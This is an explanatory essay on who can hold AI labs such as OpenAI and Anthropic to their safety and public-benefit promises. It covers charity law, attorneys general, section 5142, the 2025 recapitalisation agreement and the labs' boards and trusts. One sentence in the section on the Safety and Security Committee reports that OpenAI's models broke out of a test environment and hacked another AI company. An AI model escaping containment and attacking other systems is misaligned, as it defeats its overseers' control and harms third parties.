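# Who represents the public and the supporters of AI labs founded on a safety or public-benefit mission

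## What the labs promised, and to whom

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began in 2021 as a company with a public benefit among its stated purposes. Both build some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both promised to do it for the good of humanity rather than for investors alone. Donors gave OpenAI money because of that promise, researchers took jobs at both labs, and OpenAI repeated the promise to Congress. Whether any of these people can hold a lab to its promise depends partly on the law, which gives them less power to do so than many of them probably assumed.

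In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This mission creates a difficulty because humanity cannot hire a lawyer or appear in court. Someone has to do so on its behalf, and the candidates include state attorneys general, the labs' own directors, donors, employees, advocacy groups and lawmakers.

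People arguing about the labs often confuse mission supporters with public beneficiaries. Mission supporters gave a lab money, work or political backing because of its stated mission. Public beneficiaries are the people a charity exists to serve, which for OpenAI's nonprofit means everybody. Supporters can usually say what they gave their support for, while a beneficiary may never have heard of OpenAI. One person can easily be both, and what she can do about a broken promise depends on which role she is acting in.

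### A donor, a museum and four legal terms

OpenAI's case is complicated, so it helps to start with a simpler example. A donor gives $1 million to her city's museum, a nonprofit corporation, to buy paintings and display them to the public. The museum now owns the money, but the law requires it to use the money for that charitable purpose. Lawyers call property restricted in this way a charitable trust. Strictly speaking, a trust and a nonprofit corporation are different legal forms, but attorneys general also use "charitable trust" for a nonprofit corporation's charitable assets.

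A museum's trustees owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care toward those they serve. A trustee who sells one of the museum's paintings to his brother at half price breaches that duty.

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court, and charity law grants it to few people. The state attorney general has it and can sue to protect the charity. The museum's visitors generally do not, even though the museum exists for their benefit. The dentist's gift does not usually entitle her to sue over how the trustees behave, unless the gift agreement reserved some right to her or a statute supplies one. If she also sits on the board, she can vote, read the accounts and, in some states including California, sue her fellow trustees on the charity's behalf. As a visitor, she can do little more than write to the attorney general.

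If the museum moves its galleries into a company with outside investors, that company might be a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a public benefit named in its founding document. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier sets out the provision in full in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (2025). A duty to balance these interests is weaker than a duty to put the paintings first. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, stressed that stockholders can sue a PBC's directors over the balance but the public cannot. The attorney general can still oversee the museum and its shares in the company,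 but she has less power over the galleries than before.

### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI made its firmest promise in its certificate of incorporation, which it filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015. A copy is included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the lab sent to California's registry of charitable trusts. Under the certificate, the corporation exists exclusively for charitable or educational purposes and not for anyone's private gain. Its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to those purposes, and if OpenAI dissolves, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to another charity or to government. The commitment to openness is weaker, since the corporation only "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The beneficiary is "the public", and the word "humanity" does not appear in the certificate. The wording of the mission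 has kept changing in the tax filings that Fortune (2026) compared. The bylaws made the serving directors the corporation's only members, so donating did not give anyone a vote.

The public announcement, three days later, was warmer in tone. OpenAI (2015) wrote that it aimed to develop AI in the way that would most benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Part of the announcement was a recruiting pitch. The lab would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world, and the founders hoped that the goal and the structure were "what matters most to the best in the field".

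The same announcement put the funders' commitments at $1 billion. The funders included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, all of whom also held posts at the lab. OpenAI (2024) later counted $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, plus at least $100 million in credits and discounts from cloud-computing companies. *Not for Private Gain* puts the cash donations at $130.5 million. By either figure, the cash was less than a seventh of the pledge.

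OpenAI gave tax officials a more specific account of what it would do. In its application for tax exemption, it wrote that it did not plan "to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment" and that it intended to make its research freely available, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. A charity may lawfully change its plans, but OpenAI has moved far from these, with revenue passing $20 billion in 2025.

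In April 2018, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, gave a House subcommittee the full text of the new Charter and described it as a document "that commits our own organization to a set of principles" (Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). One principle reads "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Another commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. Using the legal term "fiduciary duty" does not create one. OpenAI's directors owed a fiduciary duty to its charitable purpose because OpenAI was a charity, and they would have owed it without the Charter.

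By 2019 OpenAI wanted billions of dollars for computing power, more than it thought donors would give. OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, which was 100 times the stake for the first round of investors, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

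That clause put the Charter into a contract for those who signed. It mainly protects the company, because it warns investors and employees that the company may sacrifice their returns and so weakens their complaints if it does. It is much less clear whether an employee could use it to complain that the company had put profit first. The announcement committed the lab to the mission "legally and personally", but also left the lab a way to loosen that commitment by saying it "may update our implementation as the world changes".

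Altman relied on this structure when he testified to Congress in May 2023. *Not for Private Gain* records that he told legislators that "binding legal commitments" capped profits and that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors.

Six months later, on 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. In its statement, OpenAI (2023) cited the mission and said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Most of the staff threatened to quit unless he returned, and within five days the board had agreed to take him back. He was formally reinstated on 29 November, with a new board of three (Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*). Two law academics have since described the episode as a defeat for the mechanism meant to keep OpenAI accountable (Murray and Andhov (2026),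 in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*). It is hard to dispute that the board lost, but less certain that the two sides were fighting over the mission, since the board identified no decision of Altman's in its statement that had harmed the mission.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI’s operations and business". The nonprofit would keep shares and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. California's attorney general was already asking questions, and in a letter that month his office cited its "responsibility to protect assets held in charitable trust", as KPBS's *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* reported. The lab gave way in May 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control. But in a letter to the attorney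 general ten days later, OpenAI (2025) rejected the claim that it had breached a "purported charitable trust".

The recapitalisation closed in October 2025. The board's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that it followed nearly a year of dialogue with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the new PBC, OpenAI Group, and at closing held 26% of its stock, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The recapitalisation removed the caps on returns. A memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) added some safeguards, including a rule that OpenAI Group's directors consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions.

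When the restructuring closed, the Foundation's stake was worth more than 900 times the cash that the donors of 2015 gave. OpenAI had argued for restructuring partly on the ground that it would multiply their gifts. Critics replied in *Not for Private Gain* that no sum of money could serve the charitable purpose as well as control over a leading AI company. They were opposing the December 2024 plan, and their argument is weaker now because the Foundation has kept the power to appoint directors. It still has some force, because those directors now run a company in which investors' returns are uncapped.

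Musk's case shows how a person's rights depend on their role. At the launch he was a donor and co-chair, and the 2017 registration form lists him as a director. While he sat on the board, he had a vote on what the charity did and a duty to it. After he left in February 2018, he had whatever rights his gifts carried and was otherwise a member of the public. He sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming among other things that it had breached a founding contract and a charitable trust. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had missed the limitation period, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. As Murray and Andhov point out, the jury never reached the question of whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission, although that question concerns everybody.

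### Anthropic, xAI and DeepMind

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and included Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, and Jack Clark, who had given Congress the Charter. Anthropic is a PBC, not a charity, and its stated public benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI cited it as a precedent when explaining its own move to that form. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a special share that lets it choose directors. Anthropic raised its money from investors, so it has no donated assets for an attorney general to protect. Its mission supporters are mainly employees, people who backed it in policy debates, and any investors who bought in for the mission as well as the return.

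Two other labs show how little a promise can bind a company. Musk's own lab, xAI, registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's counterpart to a PBC, and gave up the status the following year. Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014, but never published the members' names. Later talks about a more independent legal structure for DeepMind ended without an agreement.

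### The form of each promise

A lab's certificate of incorporation, which lawyers also call its charter, binds the corporation, and the attorney general can enforce it if the corporation is a charity. A contract binds the people who signed it. A lab can usually rewrite its policies, and OpenAI's Charter, despite its name, is a policy except where a contract refers to it. Public statements are the weakest kind of promise, but Frazier notes that courts in California and Delaware may consider outside evidence, such as an executive's remarks, in disputes over whether an organisation has kept to its articles.

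| Group | What it gave | What the lab told it | Form of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's donors | $137 million in cash by OpenAI's count, plus cloud credits | The lab would work for humanity without needing a financial return; its property would stay with charity | Public statement; certificate of incorporation |
| OpenAI's early researchers | Their work | They could publish, and the lab would share its patents | Public statement |
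| OpenAI's employees and investors from 2019 | Work and capital | The Charter outranks profit; returns have a cap | Contract |
| Members of Congress | A hearing and some goodwill | In 2018, that the Charter commits the lab; in 2023, that law caps its profits | Policy (the Charter); public statement (testimony) |
| Federal tax authority | Tax exemption | The lab planned no role in commercial products and meant to share its research freely | Statement in an official application |
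| The public | Nothing directly, apart from the tax forgone | AGI will benefit all of humanity | Policy (the Charter); certificate of incorporation |
| Anthropic's employees and investors | Work and capital | The company will develop AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit | Certificate of incorporation (as a PBC); public statement |

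## The view that the state attorney general speaks for the public

OpenAI's founders dedicated the nonprofit's property to charity, which put it under the supervision of state attorneys general, the chief lawyers of the states. This is the only one of OpenAI's promises that a public official has the job of enforcing. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, made the broadest claim for her office in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She claimed that under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The reasons behind this claim are fairly good and much older than AI, though it is an odd claim for an official of a state with about a million people to make.

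The beneficiaries of a private trust can sue a trustee who misuses its money. A charity serves a class of people too broad to list, such as the sick or the visitors to a museum, and no member of the class has a better claim than any other. If nobody could sue, the trustees would be accountable to no one. But if every member could, any visitor who disliked a museum's purchase could take it to court, the trustees would spend donors' money on lawyers, and settling with one visitor would not prevent another from suing. The law therefore gives the claim to one official, the state attorney general, who can investigate, sue and settle for the whole class.

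California used to apply this rule strictly. Under statutes of 1931 and 1947, only the attorney general could sue over a nonprofit's misuse of charitable property. Chief Justice Guerrero (2023), in *Turner v. Victoria*, traced how the state loosened the rule. In a 1964 case, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, some of a college's trustees sued the majority for allegedly diverting its assets. The attorney general had decided not to sue and had not authorised the trustees to sue either, but the California Supreme Court let their suit proceed. It reasoned that an attorney general may never hear of wrongdoing inside a charity and has other work to do, while trustees are few and well placed to see it. The court still wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits, and that concern remains the main argument against letting the general public sue.

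### Where the power comes from

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relies mainly on the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. According to the opening recitals of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the act gives him primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, making sure that charities keep to their articles of incorporation, and protecting their assets. It covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California, and the recitals cite OpenAI's nonprofit as an example.

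OpenAI signed that document, and also agreed in it that the nonprofit "operates and holds charitable assets in California". Five months earlier, it had written to the same office about a "purported charitable trust". The two positions can be reconciled, since a charity can hold charitable assets without having made the particular promises its critics allege. But OpenAI would now find it hard to argue that Bonta has no right to supervise it.

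Public.Law's *Government Code section 12596* gives the attorney general ten years from the date a claim arises to sue, and also lets him sue anyone who aids or abets a violation. Musk's fraud claim had a three-year deadline. The longer period could matter for the transfer of OpenAI's assets in 2019. According to a 2026 ruling in Musk's case, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, OpenAI moved "substantially all" of the intellectual property that the nonprofit had developed, and all its employees, into the for-profit after creating it that year. No court has decided whether this breached a charitable trust. If it did, and the claim arose when the assets moved, the attorney general could sue until at least 2029. The 2025 agreement does not prevent this, because it deals only with the recapitalisation and he reserved all his other rights. If he won, he could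 probably recover his costs too, since Public.Law's *Government Code section 12598* entitles him to reasonable legal fees and expenses from the defendants in a charitable trust case.

Delaware's attorney general draws her authority mostly from the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case. In a ruling from Delaware Courts (2026), the state's Court of Chancery cited a 1991 decision, *Oberly v. Kirby*, and described a "long-standing common law responsibility" to protect the beneficiaries of charities under Delaware law. In that small dispute, a woman wanted the court to confirm her as sole director of a family foundation from a date about six months before the meeting that had supposedly elected her, and the attorney general objected to the date. Most charity supervision probably looks more like this than like OpenAI. The attorney general also has a much harsher power under section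 284 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which lets her ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers. Nobody has seriously suggested using it on OpenAI, where it would destroy the body that is supposed to guard the mission.

### Section 5142 and the other permitted plaintiffs

In 1978 California's legislature went further than *Holt* by listing who may sue over a breach of charitable trust in section 5142 of the Corporations Code. FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code* reproduces the list.

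| Who may sue | Who that would be at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The corporation, or a member suing in its name | The OpenAI Foundation; its original bylaws made the serving directors its only members |
| An officer | The Foundation's executives |
| A director | Anyone on the Foundation's board |
| A person with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets | Possibly a donor whose gift carried conditions |
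| The attorney general | Rob Bonta |
| A relator, meaning a private party whom the attorney general permits to sue in the state's name | Anyone who obtains that permission |

Anyone else on the list who sues without the attorney general's permission has to notify him, and he may join the case. The public is not on the list. An outsider with no tie to the charity can only apply to be a relator, who has little independence under the procedure Guerrero describes. The applicant must show why the case should go forward in the people's name, and the proposed defendant has 15 days to object. If the attorney general agrees, the relator posts a $500 bond and finds guarantors for the costs. The relator then supplies money and lawyers, but the attorney general can order changes to the complaint, take over the case or dismiss it at any stage.

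Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, asked for relator status and had received no answer by March 2025, when the court ruled on their request for an injunction. Musk's three claims on the nonprofit's behalf failed because he lacked standing to bring them, as OpenAI (2026) later reminded the court.

Directors are in a much stronger position, as Debra Turner's case shows. She sat on the board of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, a California charity, and was the only director to oppose a settlement with the founder's disinherited son that eventually cost $15 million. She sued her colleagues in May 2017. That November they re-elected one another and left her out. Two lower courts then threw out her lawsuit because she was no longer a director. The California Supreme Court reversed them in 2023, holding that a director must hold her seat only when she files. Otherwise, as Guerrero pointed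 out, directors accused of wrongdoing could end a lawsuit by removing the director who brought it. The ruling would protect a dissenting member of the OpenAI Foundation's board if section 5142 applies to OpenAI.

Whether section 5142 applies to OpenAI is unsettled. The legislature wrote the statute for nonprofits incorporated in California, and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware. Courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about how a corporation runs itself, and the 2025 agreement defines the directors' duties by reference to Delaware law. But Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, applied section 5142 and a related section on self-dealing to OpenAI in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). She did not discuss where OpenAI was incorporated, so the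 order is weak authority on this question. A dissenting director might also rely on *Holt*, which rests on the general law of trusts and predates the statute. The question matters little for Bonta, because the Supervision Act expressly covers out-of-state nonprofits.

In a suit under section 5142, a court may cancel or block a contract only if every party to it is in the case and doing so would be fair. It also may not do so if one of the parties paid value in good faith without actually knowing of the restriction on the charity's property. Investors have put billions of dollars into OpenAI. Those who invested from 2019 signed papers agreeing that the Charter came before their returns, so they could hardly claim to know nothing about the mission, but they would certainly argue about what else they knew. Stopping a deal before it closes is much easier than unwinding it afterwards, which explains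 much of how the two attorneys general handled OpenAI.

### The reviews of 2024 and 2025

Both offices were looking into OpenAI before it announced a plan. The consumer group Public Citizen had been writing to them since the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, arguing that OpenAI no longer behaved like a nonprofit. It wanted any for-profit that took control of OpenAI to pay a wholly separate charity for that control. Blue Cross of California set the precedent in the 1990s, when it gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving assets into a for-profit subsidiary. KPBS reported that Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, put the price for OpenAI at $30 billion or more.

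Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI meant to convert. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta described an investigation lasting a year and a half, which would mean it began in the spring of 2024, before hers.

California's first known written demand came on 6 December 2024. Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy attorney general, asked OpenAI to explain by 8 January how it intended to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, what its restructuring plan was and what the assets were worth. When reporters asked whether OpenAI had replied, the attorney general's office said it could not comment on an ongoing investigation. This is normal practice, for good reasons, but it left the people Bonta was representing with no way of knowing how their case was going.

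Six days after Lamerdin's letter, Meta wrote to Bonta urging him to stop the conversion. Musk was asking a federal court to do the same. Both compete with OpenAI. They may have been right about the law, but their involvement is a fair argument for leaving the claim with a public official, because the private parties with the most money to spend on defending OpenAI's mission would also gain if OpenAI struggled to raise capital.

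Jennings hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the transaction. Her department lists three aims: to keep the safety mission ahead of the company's financial interests, to keep the nonprofit in control, and to get the nonprofit fair treatment in both money and access to OpenAI's technology. In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, but it is assessing its own success, and Musk's lawsuit and the critics' open letters also pressed OpenAI to drop the plan. Nobody could seriously dispute that the two attorneys general had the right to sue over the conversion, whereas OpenAI disputed Musk's right at every stage.

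Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the open letter of the same name, wrote to both offices that month to object to the revised plan. It said the new company's directors would have no primary duty to advance the mission. The attorneys general later secured a rule that partly addressed this objection by requiring directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions.

OpenAI gave formal notice of the recapitalisation on 10 and 13 October 2025. Bonta's office and OpenAI reached their agreement on 27 October. The next day, Jennings announced a statement of no objection, on conditions that largely match California's, and OpenAI completed the recapitalisation. Fortune (2025) described her decision as a critical regulatory hurdle for the company.

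The public lost ground compared with the structure OpenAI had before the restructuring, but the outcome appears better than the December 2024 plan. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have kept only a minority shareholder's powers, and the attorneys general would have lost nearly all their oversight of the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and calls the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but also a substantial improvement on the plan. The second judgment deserves some weight because it comes from opponents of the restructuring. Neither attorney general took OpenAI to court, so no judge ruled on whether the restructuring was lawful, and the public cannot tell what the two offices asked for and failed to get.

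### What OpenAI agreed to let the attorney general see

Before the 2025 agreement, an attorney general could investigate OpenAI but had no set schedule for doing so. Now OpenAI must make senior people available to the California attorney general's office every quarter, and more often as needed. Members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also help set an agenda in advance and provide timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission. In Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*, Jennings said her office would monitor the company quarterly alongside California's.

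OpenAI Group must also publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward its mission. Delaware does not require public reports from PBCs, and this is the only supervisory term that requires publication. The agreement does not oblige anyone to publish what OpenAI tells the attorney general in the meetings. It also does not specify what the annual report must contain, so the report could consist mostly of user numbers and medical anecdotes.

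Under paragraph 5, the nonprofit's board owes fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, to the mission and to "the public beneficiaries of the NFP" (the nonprofit). The board owes these duties "in accordance with Delaware law", which suggests that the paragraph restates existing duties without creating new ones. OpenAI's written agreement is still useful because, if the directors favoured investors over the public, the attorney general could accuse them of breaching their duties under Delaware law and also accuse OpenAI of breaking a contract. Disputes under the agreement go to the San Francisco Superior Court, whose jurisdiction both sides accepted, so he would not first have to argue that a California court can hear a case against a Delaware corporation.

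The attorney general has only indirect power over OpenAI's business, because charity law governs the OpenAI Foundation and not OpenAI Group. If the company released a dangerous model for commercial reasons, he would ask why the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee had not stopped it, or why the Foundation had kept the directors who approved it. Not For Private Gain interprets his powers this way, and considers his role much narrower than before, when the nonprofit managed the whole enterprise and he could question any of its decisions. It also thinks he may supervise OpenAI more in practice, because the agreement gives him specific terms to check and regular meetings for doing so. Both points seem right.

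### Twenty-one days' notice

For a few major changes the agreement requires a warning. The nonprofit must write to the attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the company's mission in its Delaware charter
- an amendment that removes the nonprofit's sole right to appoint the company's directors, or otherwise materially weakens the special Class N stock that carries it
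- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The notice must include all material facts. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so OpenAI cannot start the 21 days with a vague letter. The attorney general can demand more information and hire experts to review the proposal, and the nonprofit pays their reasonable costs. This matters because a state office that oversees thousands of charities would otherwise have to pay for bankers and AI specialists from its own budget.

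The agreement gives the attorney general notice of a proposal but no veto over it. Its drafters clearly knew how to write a veto, since paragraph 7 requires the company to get the nonprofit's "prior written approval" for a list of major decisions, and paragraph 9 gives the Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right". One clause mentions the cost of his "making the determination", which sounds like some kind of decision, but the agreement attaches no consequence to it. If he dislikes a proposal, he has three weeks to talk OpenAI out of it or ask a judge to block it. To persuade the judge, he would need to show a breach of trust, of duty or of the agreement, not just that the proposal was unwise.

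The difference between notice and a veto may be smaller in practice than it looks. Nobody has pointed to a formal veto in the 2025 review either, yet OpenAI made substantial concessions to obtain two promises not to object. Investors do not like to fund a transaction that a state is about to challenge, so an attorney general who is willing to sue can get much of what a veto would provide, as long as the deal needs outside money and has not yet closed. Jennings has said that she would sue if she had to, but a successor known to dislike litigation would get much less out of the same 21 days.

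Three weeks is also short, given that the last review took more than a year. The quarterly meetings should help, since the office ought to know roughly what is coming.

A bigger weakness is that a lab can drift from its mission without doing anything on the list. OpenAI does not have to give 21 days' notice before it releases a model, lobbies against a safety law or cuts its safety staff. It does have to give California advance notice, with no fixed period, of any material change to the Safety and Security Committee's authority, and Delaware secured advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". These notice requirements all concern changes to the lab's structure. If the structure stays the same but the people running the lab care less about the mission each year, the attorney general has to notice that himself.

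### Whether anyone else could enforce the agreement

A member of the public probably could not enforce the agreement between the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit, because paragraph 23 says its terms apply only to those two parties. Contract law sometimes lets outsiders enforce a promise made for their benefit, and a member of the public could point to the words "public beneficiaries" in paragraph 5. But a court that accepted this argument would give everyone alive a right to sue, which charity law is meant to prevent. It would also have to explain why the disputes clause mentions only the two parties.

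Outsiders could still use the agreement as evidence. A Foundation director with her own standing to sue might cite a broken term to show that her colleagues had breached their duties, and a journalist or campaigner can compare the annual reports with what OpenAI promised. But none of them could ask a judge to order OpenAI to hold the quarterly meetings.

The two parties can also end the agreement whenever both consent in writing, without asking anyone else or holding a hearing. Bonta promised not to object to the recapitalisation on condition that OpenAI had given him complete and accurate information, so if OpenAI had withheld something material, he could argue that the promise no longer bound him.

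This puts a lot of trust in one elected official, and Bonta was bargaining for California as well as for humanity. The agreement's recitals mention OpenAI's jobs, its tax revenue and its billion dollars a year of economic benefit to the state. In paragraph 1, OpenAI agrees to keep both headquarters in California, subject to the mission and its directors' duties. Bonta listed this commitment among his main concessions, alongside safety. Keeping OpenAI in the state is a reasonable goal for a California politician, but it is worth very little to a beneficiary in Lagos, who has the same interest in OpenAI's mission as a beneficiary in Oakland but no vote for the official enforcing it. A lab that can threaten to leave also has leverage over a state that wants it to stay. No public evidence shows that Bonta accepted weaker safety terms in exchange, but the possibility can't be ruled out because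 the negotiations were private.

### Labs that were never charities

The attorney general's power over OpenAI comes from the nonprofit and the charitable property it holds. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation funded by investors, has neither, and only its stockholders can sue over its stated public benefit. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI's original plan would have left the public just as powerless.

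An attorney general can still sue Anthropic for deceiving its customers or breaking some other general law, as she could sue a car maker. She would be enforcing that law, and the case would only incidentally concern whether Anthropic had served humanity's long-term benefit.

If both labs released a model over the objections of their own safety staff, Bonta could ask OpenAI for an explanation at the next quarterly meeting, find out whether its Safety and Security Committee had considered anything besides the mission, and sue the nonprofit's directors if he thought they had failed in their duty. He would have no charity-law question to ask Anthropic. This difference follows from the legal form each lab's founders chose at the start and has little to do with which lab is more careful. The founders of a future lab can avoid this kind of supervision by not starting it as a charity.

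## The view that the labs' own boards and trusts represent the public

California's attorney general hears from OpenAI's executives once a quarter, but no charity regulator hears from Anthropic's. Both labs' answer is that they have placed people inside the company, or just above it, to look after the mission. These are the directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and, at Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who elect most of the company's board.

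The main argument for this arrangement is that directors can act before a model is released. Suppose a lab's tests show that a new model can help a novice break into hospital computers, and the company plans to release it in three days. An outsider would not know about the test. A director can read the results, question the engineers who ran it and vote for a delay before the release, without having to prove that anyone broke the law or even that harm is likely. A judge would normally see the case months later, after millions of people had used the model. A board can also replace the lab's executives, while a judge who orders the lab to be more careful has to rely on them to obey.

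Anthropic added a legal argument when it announced its trust in 2023. A public benefit corporation (PBC) may weigh the public's interests against profit, but Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". If only investors can replace directors, the directors have good reason to keep investors happy, whatever their legal duties allow. Anthropic wanted someone other than investors to have the power to replace directors when the company's decisions would affect people far beyond the company.

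OpenAI had already given its nonprofit board that power, but when the board dismissed Sam Altman, it could not prevent his return. Microsoft, venture capitalists and the staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for him to come back, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust. Asked about a repeat in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, she answered, "Yes, I think we could." Both labs have since changed their structures, so answering the question now requires checking again who can remove whom.

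### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

The Foundation's Class N stock gives it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and also lets it remove them. This power does not depend on its 26% stake. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell every ordinary share and still choose the directors. She wrote the article with Orson Aguilar to warn investors about this arrangement, but it is good for the public because OpenAI Group can sell stock to new investors without giving them the right to choose its directors.

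The power to appoint directors is much weaker than the power to run the company, which the nonprofit had before October 2025. The nonprofit also had the right to govern AGI once OpenAI built it. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept AGI off the market if it thought that would be better for humanity. The Foundation no longer has this right, which Not For Private Gain calls "a poignant loss". If the Foundation dislikes a commercial decision, it can replace the people who made it, but their successors may decide the same way.

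The Foundation is in a stronger position on safety and security issues, where OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission. If releasing a model two months early would bring in $3 billion, an ordinary PBC's directors could count that money in favour of an early release. When the question is about safety, OpenAI Group's directors must ignore the money and can release early only if doing so serves the mission.

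A lot therefore depends on what counts as a safety question. The attorneys general defined the term to include everything that members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee do and decide. Bracy complains that OpenAI Group's articles leave "safety and security decisions" undefined. Neither text helps much with a decision that the committee never looks at. Cutting the budget for testing affects safety, but an executive could describe it as ordinary cost control. Lobbying against a safety law is another doubtful case, and Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly cover it. When OpenAI's executives call a decision commercial, a committee member has to notice and object.

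The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its members can therefore act because they think a policy is too lax, without showing that anybody broke it. The chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on OpenAI Group's board, and the Foundation is entitled to see the company's research and models and to talk to its employees. The committee comes closest to the inside representative that the labs' argument describes.

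The public does not know exactly how far the committee's powers go. The agreement with the attorneys general describes them partly by reference to the committee's practice before the recapitalisation, and Not For Private Gain suggests that an unpublished document of September 2024 sets out that practice. The emphasis on release is also a little dated. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and a halt to release would not have prevented this. The committee also oversees development, so it can probably demand changes to how OpenAI trains and tests its models, but the agreement does not expressly mention stopping a training run.

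### One set of directors on two boards

When OpenAI completed its recapitalisation, the Foundation and OpenAI Group had the same directors, with one exception. The Foundation had the power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors, so its own directors would mostly have been using that power on themselves.

A director who sits on both boards might vote, as a director of OpenAI Group, for an aggressive advertising business because it will please investors and seems to do the public no great harm. As a director of the Foundation, she would owe her loyalty to the mission and have to consider whether the people who voted for advertising, including herself, should keep their seats. The attorneys general required directors with both roles to attend annual training on their duties, which is sensible but will not make her judge her own vote harshly. Not For Private Gain doubts that even well-informed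 and conscientious directors could consistently keep the two roles apart. If they end up loyal mainly to the company, it argues, the Foundation's power over the company's board becomes "effectively meaningless".

That seems right about commercial decisions, but the overlap does less harm in safety decisions, where a director must consider only the mission on either board. The overlap also gives the Foundation's board better access to information. Directors of OpenAI Group routinely see its plans and accounts, while a wholly separate Foundation board would depend on what the company's managers chose to tell it, or on knowing what to ask for. The worst conflict probably arises over whether to treat a profitable decision as a safety question, since that determines which duty applies.

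Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies, and Not For Private Gain raises concerns about members with ties to OpenAI through other businesses. The Foundation also has a financial reason to avoid delaying releases. It holds a warrant that will give it more stock if OpenAI Group's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years, which is less likely if a committee delays releases.

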